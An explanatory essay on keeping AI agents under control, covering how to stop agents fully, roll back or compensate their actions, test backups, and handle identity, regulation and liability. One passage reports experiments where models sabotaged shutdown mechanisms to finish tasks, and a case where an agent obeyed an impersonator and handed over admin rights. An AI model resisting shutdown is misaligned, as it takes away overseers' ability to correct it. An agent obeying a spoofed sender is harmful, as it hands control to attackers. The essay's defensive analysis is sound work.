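Checks will miss some mistakes. Suppose the small shop's agent misreads the courier's records and starts refunding parcels that have arrived. The owner has to halt the agent, recover the money it has paid out, and keep answering customers whose parcels are missing. An organisation can have any one of these abilities without the others. The owner might be able to halt the agent in seconds, for example, but have no way to reclaim the refunds and nobody to handle the next complaint.

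### What a stop has to cover

Ending the program that runs an agent may not end the agent's work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what can outlive the program, including delegated tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials. At the shop, a full stop might have to cover all of these:

| What may continue | Example | How to stop it |
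|---|---|---|
| The program | The agent is partway through a complaint | End the program and block automatic restarts |
| Subagents | A subagent is tracing a parcel with the courier | End each one separately |
| Scheduled jobs | A job retries failed refunds at midnight | Delete it from the scheduler |
| Queued requests | Twelve refunds are waiting at the payment service | Cancel them there |
| Live credentials | A token for placing orders is valid for another hour | Revoke it with the supplier |

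An agent's action can still go through after the operator appears to have stopped the agent. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, the operator cancels a task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees the program exit. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program there completes the action.

Zhu and Wang propose that each outside service set up a barrier, after which it refuses any request that relies on the cancelled authority. The system then reports that everything is closed, that something is still live, or that the status is unknown. It never treats a lack of response as success. In their small set of tests, cancelling the task alone did not stop an action that was already scheduled, but adding the barriers did. The method needs the outside services to cooperate, and many may offer no way to check or block pending actions.

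The stop controls built into agent software can fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them an action could still take effect after the run had apparently stopped.

Revoking credentials works whatever the program is doing, as long as the revocation reaches every copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking one credential also cancels every credential derived from it, including those that subagents hold. The shop would not need to know how many subagents there were.

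Stopping the whole system may take more than one company. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places to halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If the model's supplier cuts off a shop's agent, for example, the agent can't plan anything new, but the payment service may still carry out the refund requests it has already received.

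### Agents that resist a stop, or obey the wrong person

Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. Perez cites experiments in which some leading models, despite instructions to allow a shutdown, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The scenarios were artificial, and a benchmark of more realistic situations found a rate of about 16%. Perez points out that a model's resistance has no effect unless the surrounding program acts on the model's output. If the owner can revoke the payment key from an account the agent can't access, it doesn't matter much what the model writes.

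An agent can also stop too readily. In another case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The system that receives a stop command therefore has to check who sent it.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Suppose the owner stops the parcel agent after the payment service has paid a refund but before the agent has recorded it in the customer database. The payment service lists the refund as paid, but the shop's records still show it as owed. An employee who relies on the shop's records may pay the customer again.

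The program can reduce this risk by writing a note before each call ("about to refund order 4417") and another when the result arrives. After a stop, staff can check any call that has a first note but no second.

The shop could also offer two kinds of stop. A controlled stop lets the agent finish the complaints it has started but gives it no new ones. An emergency stop cuts it off immediately. Perez notes that standards for industrial machinery make a similar distinction, because cutting the power abruptly can be dangerous. In a chemical plant, it may release heat and pressure that the running process was controlling. A controlled stop is better if the owner only wants to update the agent. If the agent is refunding the wrong people, an emergency stop is better, because letting it finish could mean more wrong refunds.

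### Rollback in one database

Rollback means returning a system to the state it was in before an action. It works best inside a single database. Suppose the shop moves ten pairs of boots from its warehouse to its showroom. The database has to subtract ten from one count and add ten to the other. Programmers group the two changes into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. If the power fails after the subtraction, the database uses its log to restore the original count when it restarts. It can also lock both counts until the transaction ends, so that nobody else changes them.

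The companies in the parcel task each have their own database. Once the payment service has completed a refund, the supplier's database cannot cancel it. The companies could in principle lock the relevant records until every step had succeeded, but Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* explains that a shared lock takes a lot of resources and can be impossible to obtain if the network between the systems fails. The supplier would also have to hold back stock from other customers while the shop's agent decided what to do next.

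### Compensating actions

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed a method that avoids the shared lock, to stop long transactions from tying up a database. The method splits a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and gives the short ones compensating transactions that undo their effects. If the steps are T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, the compensating transactions are C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. When a saga fails after T₃, the system runs C₃, then C₂, then C₁.

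Other work can happen between the steps, so a counter-step can't simply restore the old data. Suppose the shop has 30 pairs of boots, the first step sets aside ten, and another customer then buys two. The counter-step has to add ten to the current count of 18, giving 28, because restoring the original 30 would erase the sale.

Engineers later applied sagas to separate services. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* uses the example of a trip whose bookings are spread across several databases. The parcel task can work in the same way:

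| Step | Counter-step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £80 | Cancel the refund if it is still pending, or ask the customer to pay again | The customer may refuse |
| Reorder ten pairs | Cancel the order | A cancellation fee, or boots already on their way |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has already read the first email |

Running the counter-steps makes sense if the whole task was a mistake, such as when a neighbour had the parcel all along. If the task failed only because the supplier's system was down, the customer is still owed the refund, and the shop should keep trying to reorder the boots.

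*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a counter-step is itself an action that needs permission and can fail. If the owner stops the agent by revoking all its credentials, the agent can't cancel the orders it has placed. The shop therefore needs a separate recovery account, which a person or an ordinary program can use after the agent has stopped.

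After a timeout, the shop may not know whether a refund went through. If the refund failed and the shop asks the customer to pay it back, the customer loses £80. The shop therefore has to check what each service did before it runs any counter-steps.

Agents make compensation harder because they change their plans as they go, so nobody can list every counter-step beforehand. One system, SagaLLM, has a language model write the counter-steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model can invent details such as which order to cancel. It is safer for a programmer to write a counter-step for each tool and for the surrounding program to log every call. According to *POLAR* (2026), another system, STRATUS, keeps its executed actions in a stack so that an undo agent can revert them.

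Undoing actions is even harder when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent orders ten pairs of boots and another promises two of them to customers. If the first agent then cancels the order, the second can't keep its promises. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats coordinating such rollbacks as an unsolved problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works describe any way to roll back actions.

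### Which actions can an organisation undo?

Organisations can sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them:

| Type | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The system can return to its earlier state | Editing a file with saved versions, suspending an account, changing a setting |
| Compensable | A second action can offset most of the effect | Placing an order, booking a courier, paying a refund |
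| Irreversible | No later action removes the main effect | Sending an email, publishing private data, deleting the only copy of a file |

The type depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Changing a price is reversible until somebody buys at the wrong price. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists. An organisation can also move actions into a safer type by delaying them. If the shop's email system holds each message for 15 minutes before sending it, the owner can withdraw the message during that time.

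### Backups and a lost television series

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere because the finished edit had been deleted. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, blamed an AI agent that the production company had given access to its server. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) repeated the newspaper's claim that hundreds of days of work were lost.

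TV4 rejects that explanation. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found that human error caused the deletion, no AI was involved and a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 may have wanted to protect its production company, but a named executive's account of an investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, so the case should not count as an example of an agent deleting data.

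It does show the danger of an untested backup, whoever deleted the edit. Staff may not discover that a backup is broken until they need it. They can find out earlier by regularly restoring a copy and checking that it opens and is complete.

A working backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the ones PocketOS's agent seemed to delete along with the database. The agent's credentials should not give access to the backups, and at least one copy should be on a system that blocks deletions for a set period, even by administrators.

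Restoring a backup can itself create inconsistencies. Suppose the agent pays 40 refunds of £80 during the day, and at 4 pm the shop restores its customer database from a copy made at midnight. The refunds are now missing from the shop's database, though the payment service still has a record of them. If the agent starts again from the restored database, it could pay the same £3,200 again. Staff need to compare the two sets of records before restarting the agent.

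### When a stop comes too late

The main objection to relying on shutdown and rollback is that they may fail in the cases that matter most. Perez imagines an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports a real but less serious case, in which the director had to rush to stop an agent from deleting her inbox. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover.

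Past incidents give the objection some support. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. That figure covers deepfakes and biased risk scores as well as agents, so it can't show how often a stop would fail for an agent. Stops were more common for more autonomous systems.

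Automatic stops can deal with part of the speed problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's claim that one of its designs can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted boundary. But an agent can refund the wrong customer without leaving that boundary. Delaying the refund is more useful in that case because it gives people time to notice the mistake.

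Some actions, such as cutting power to prevent a fire, are worthless if delayed, and a company can delay only its own agents. The objection is therefore strongest for actions that are urgent, irreversible and spread across several firms. An organisation that can't check such an action beforehand has good reason not to let an agent take it.

The objection is much weaker for most other work. Anthropic judged 0.8% of tool calls irreversible, so holding those calls back for a few minutes would delay little of the work, though the share may be higher outside software development.

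### Carrying on without the agent

When an agent is stopped, somebody still has to do its work. To take over, the shop's employees need their own logins, a written procedure that doesn't depend on the agent, and a list of the complaints that can't wait.

Practice runs show whether the procedure works. The shop could switch off the agent for one morning every three months and have staff handle the complaints. Staff might discover that the supplier's password has expired, or that nobody knows how to cancel an order. It is better to discover such problems during a practice run because the shop can switch the agent back on.

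A second supplier helps if the first one's model becomes unavailable. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The public one, Claude Fable 5, did not return worldwide until 1 July. It had been on sale for only three days before the withdrawal, so few customers could have come to depend on it. The same order a year after release would have been far more disruptive.

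The shop has to test its prompts and tools on the second model regularly, or the switch may fail when the shop needs it. A second model also doesn't help if both suppliers use the same cloud company and it has an outage.

An exit plan covers a permanent move away from a supplier. It sets out how the organisation would retrieve its data, prompts and the agent's saved notes, who would take over the work, and how long the old supplier must keep the service running during the move. It should also include revoking the old supplier's credentials, since a forgotten token could still give access to the organisation's systems years later.

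### What the EU requires of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes much of this compulsory for banks, insurers, payment companies and most other regulated financial firms. It has applied since January 2025. DORA covers digital technology in general rather than AI agents in particular, but a model that a bank uses over the internet would normally count as an outside technology service. Among other things, firms must:

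- test their continuity plans for critical functions at least once a year;
- test their backups periodically, and restore data onto systems kept separate from the original ones;
- maintain spare technical capacity that is adequate for their needs;
- prepare and test an exit plan for outside services that support critical or important functions.

The smallest firms have lighter duties. An exit plan has to identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house.

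These rules deal well with the loss of a supplier, but less directly with the loss of skills. A bank could plan to replace one AI supplier with another and still have no employees who could do the work themselves. Perez argues for a stricter duty that would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI failure, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. Perez finds no such duty in existing continuity rules, but the examples are American, and DORA comes closer to it.

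### The cost of spare capacity

Spare capacity costs money every day and may rarely be needed. Suppose a standby employee costs a shop £30,000 a year, and each day without the agent or a replacement costs it £1,000. The employee would have to prevent 30 lost days a year to justify the expense. If the agent fails for only two days a year, the shop would do better to accept the loss.

Keeping a smaller manual capacity in regular use is much cheaper. If the shop gets 400 complaints a day, its two trained employees could stay in practice by handling 5% of them by hand. Those 20 complaints would take four hours in total. If both employees worked full time during an outage, they could handle a fifth of the usual volume.

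An outage at a hospital pharmacy can harm patients, so the pharmacy can justify far more spare capacity than a shop can. Competition may still push organisations to cut this capacity, because they save money immediately and face the consequences only when the agent fails.

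## Shared identification, standards and law

The small shop can cap its agent's refunds, stop the agent and train staff to take over from it. But the agent acts in systems owned by a payment service, a courier and a supplier, and some of these companies may have their own agents. If the supplier's agent misreads an order, the shop can't switch that agent off or read its logs, and may not know which model it runs on.

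### Three settings

Reid and colleagues sort uses of agents by the rules that all the interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same rules, such as the terms of an online marketplace. In an open environment, agents meet on the internet with no central authority. A company chooses its setting when it decides where to send its agent. For the shop, the settings might compare like this:

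| What the shop may want to do | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know who is behind an agent | Yes | If the rules require a check | Only if the agent can prove it |
| Test all the agents together | Yes | If the other members take part | No |
| Read the logs | All of them | Its own, and any that others must share | Its own |
| Stop an agent | Any of them | Its own, though the marketplace may suspend others | Its own |
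| Cancel an order | Usually | Within an agreed period | Only if the other side consents |

Federated rules can replace some of the lost safeguards, but somebody has to write them. For example, the shop's agent might use "deadline" for the day the boots arrive, while the supplier's agent uses it for the day they leave the factory. Each agent would complete the order correctly by its own definition, so neither would report an error. Reid and colleagues suggest agreeing on definitions, testing the agents together, and naming an arbitrator in advance. But arbitration takes people days or weeks, and agents can make a hundred more commitments in minutes.

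Some limits work only if they apply to everyone. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which language models shared a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. A firm that told only its own agents to hold back would leave more of a shared resource for its competitors' agents.

In an open environment, a company has to distrust every unknown agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 prompt injection attempts in 72 hours. Few companies send their own agents into such places yet, and the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly kept their customer-facing agents tightly scripted. But consumers' agents have begun to use services built for people, so a company may have to deal with unknown agents even if it has none of its own.

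### Agent infrastructure

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that making each agent safer will not be enough. They compare agents to drivers. Training improves drivers, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. By "agent infrastructure" they mean technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that do three jobs:

- attribute an agent's actions and properties to that agent, its user or another responsible party;
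- shape how agents deal with other agents, people and services;
- detect harmful actions and put them right, for example through incident reports and rollback.

One proposal for shaping interactions is to give agents a separate entrance to a service, called an agent channel. If malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a payment service could close that entrance while people kept paying through the normal one. This protects the service only if most agents use the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with simpler pages and higher usage limits, but warned in 2025 that this might work only while agents had trouble with websites made for people. Agents have since become much better at using such websites, so the incentive has probably weakened.

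Chan and colleagues also point out that a company benefits from rollback even if nobody else adopts it, whereas an identifier is useless until other companies recognise it.

### What an agent identifier would contain

At a minimum, an identifier would be a unique number for one instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. Each copy needs its own number because thousands of shops may use the same product, and only one copy may be misbehaving. The number could link to the person or company behind the agent, and to certificates about its tools, how much it may do without approval and how it handles sensitive data.

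Suppose the shop's agent orders boots from a new supplier. The agent's identifier might link to the shop's company registration and to a certificate stating that a person reviews any order above £2,000. If an order for £50,000 arrived with no sign of a review, the supplier could hold it and call the shop. If a subagent had placed the order, the subagent's identifier could point back to the agent that created it. An OAuth token can't do all this, because it works for one service and can't connect an agent's activity there with its activity elsewhere.

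Nobody has settled who should issue agents' identifiers. The issuer could be the developer, a company that already runs logins for other websites, or a government. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates.

Checking an identifier is the easier part, because digital signatures already exist. The developer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The agent's program signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests this way, and Cloudflare offers websites a system for checking signed agents. The signature proves whose product sent the request, but proving that the user authorised a purchase needs something like the delegation tokens that South and colleagues proposed.

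### Privacy, forgery and market power

An identifier that works everywhere could let companies combine records of what a person's agent buys, reads and asks. Chan and colleagues add that leaked records would show attackers which agents are worth attacking and which websites to plant instructions on. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. As a partial remedy, an intermediary could hold the user's name and confirm only that a real person or company is responsible, revealing more when the law requires it. Internet providers already do something similar in criminal investigations. But the intermediary would also attract thieves.

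Signatures are hard to forge, but someone who steals the secret key can sign as the agent, and an attacker who fools a genuine agent doesn't need the key. Certificates can also be worthless. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. A bad certificate for agents could do more harm than none if it led a supplier to drop its own checks.

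Identifiers could also strengthen companies that are already powerful. A website that can recognise a malicious agent can also recognise and block a competitor's agent. If large platforms demanded an expensive certificate, small developers might not be able to afford it. Rules on who may refuse an agent, and for what reasons, would therefore matter as much as the design of the identifier.

### The EU's AI Act

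The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it also applies to companies based elsewhere that sell or use AI in the EU. Its human oversight duties cover systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar means. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

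These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU governments gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act keep their August 2026 date, including the full enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

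Even then, the duties will not apply to many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain products and eight listed areas, such as education, employment and justice. If Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, recruited staff in the EU, that work would probably be high-risk. The agent that refunds lost parcels and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database probably would not be.

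Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company could not avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out, or by splitting a high-risk decision between an orchestrating agent and its subagents. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but in its *AI Act Update* (2026), Skadden expects them to influence regulators.

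Gardhouse and colleagues mainly criticize the Act for treating AI as a product whose risks a company can assess before release. An agent's risks depend on where it works and which tools its user connects. They give the example of an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine. After improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

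They also describe a problem of many hands, in which one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third connects it to live systems. Each has information the others need, and the Act relies heavily on them to share it. Enforcement is also divided between national authorities and the AI Office.

Article 14 is somewhat more flexible than this criticism suggests, because it requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could perhaps comply by using automatic stops and reviews of whole plans instead of asking a person to approve every action. But a company could also appoint a trained overseer who approves nearly everything, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Whether the duty improves oversight will depend on whether regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch mistakes.

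### Guidance from the US and Singapore

The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 and has asked companies how to secure agents. Its cybersecurity centre also published Booth and colleagues' proposal on agent identity. None of this binds private companies, but a customer can make a NIST standard binding by writing it into a contract, which is how voluntary standards often spread. NIST's work on identity could help a supplier establish which agent placed an order and who authorised it, but not who pays if the order was a mistake.

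Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is also voluntary. It advises organisations that deploy agents to limit an agent's access beforehand, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It treats identity as one of the basic limits, so that an organisation can track each agent and know who is responsible for it. The framework creates no new penalties or right to compensation, though existing laws still apply to what agents do.

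Voluntary guidance can change faster than legislation, which is useful when agents improve every few months. It has the least effect on companies that don't want to follow it. Neither country's guidance settles whether an agent may access a service against the owner's wishes, and in the US that question has gone to court.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon's best precedent was Facebook's win against a company called Power Ventures. According to Jones Day (2026), that ruling lets a platform shut out a third party even if users willingly gave the third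 party their passwords.

In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. A stay kept the ban from taking effect, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban.

The appeals court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. In a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), they called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried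 that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using agents.

The ruling is narrow. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for what the assistant does, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026) warns that more autonomous agents could still create liability. An agent that ran on its developer's servers and logged in from there would be a harder case.

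On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach. It filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The question of access could reopen if the lower court finds that the assistant works differently from how the appeals judges understood it.

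Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon said Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

### Whose interests should decide?

Customers benefit if they can choose their own agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the appeals court gave this weight, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

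Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also has a real security interest, because a shop that can't tell agents from people will find it harder to investigate fraud or stop a faulty agent that places the same order repeatedly.

But Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). FindLaw reports that Amazon disputes this and says Perplexity's assistant would give customers a "degraded shopping experience". Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised pages could reflect either commercial interest or concern for shoppers.

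Requiring agents to identify themselves would address much of the security concern and place little burden on customers. A complete ban goes further and also protects Amazon from competition, so it needs stronger evidence of harm. As a compromise, platforms could admit any agent that identifies itself and meets published security rules, and apply the same rules to their own agents. Platforms would still write the rules, so someone independent would have to hear complaints.

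The ruling may also leave customers open to legal claims. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. Few people read a shop's terms before sending an agent there.

### Who pays when a chain of agents causes harm?

An agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe anyone money. Responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around it, and the organisation that uses the agent is usually the easiest to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

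Liability is harder to settle when more companies are involved. Suppose the shop's agent orders 1,000 pairs of boots instead of ten, and the supplier's agent accepts. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The shop may owe the money unless it can show, for example, that the supplier should have recognised the mistake. It could try to recover its loss from the company that sold it the agent, but software contracts often cap what the seller owes. That company would have the same difficulty recovering money from the model's developer.

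To win a claim, people outside these contracts usually have to prove that somebody was careless. If a customer's address leaks, the cause might be that the shop gave the agent a credential with broad access, or it might be a weakness in the model or a fault in the agent software. The evidence may be in three companies' logs that the customer cannot read. Identifiers and signed records of who approved what would make such claims easier to prove, though they would not settle how to divide the blame.

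The EU is easing part of this burden. From 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will need to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Where several companies are liable, the person can claim the full amount from any of them. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property or the loss of personal files, so a company like PocketOS could not use the directive to recover lost business. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

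There is a good argument for making the organisation that deploys an agent pay first, because it decides which credentials the agent gets and whether a person checks large orders, and the victim knows whom to sue. But a small shop can't inspect or retrain a model, and if it bears the whole loss, the developer has less reason to fix a flaw that affects thousands of customers. The shop therefore needs a realistic way to recover money from the developer when a flaw in the model caused the loss. Insurers could help by paying the victim and then pursuing the developer, since they can afford a dispute that would cost the shop more than it had lost.
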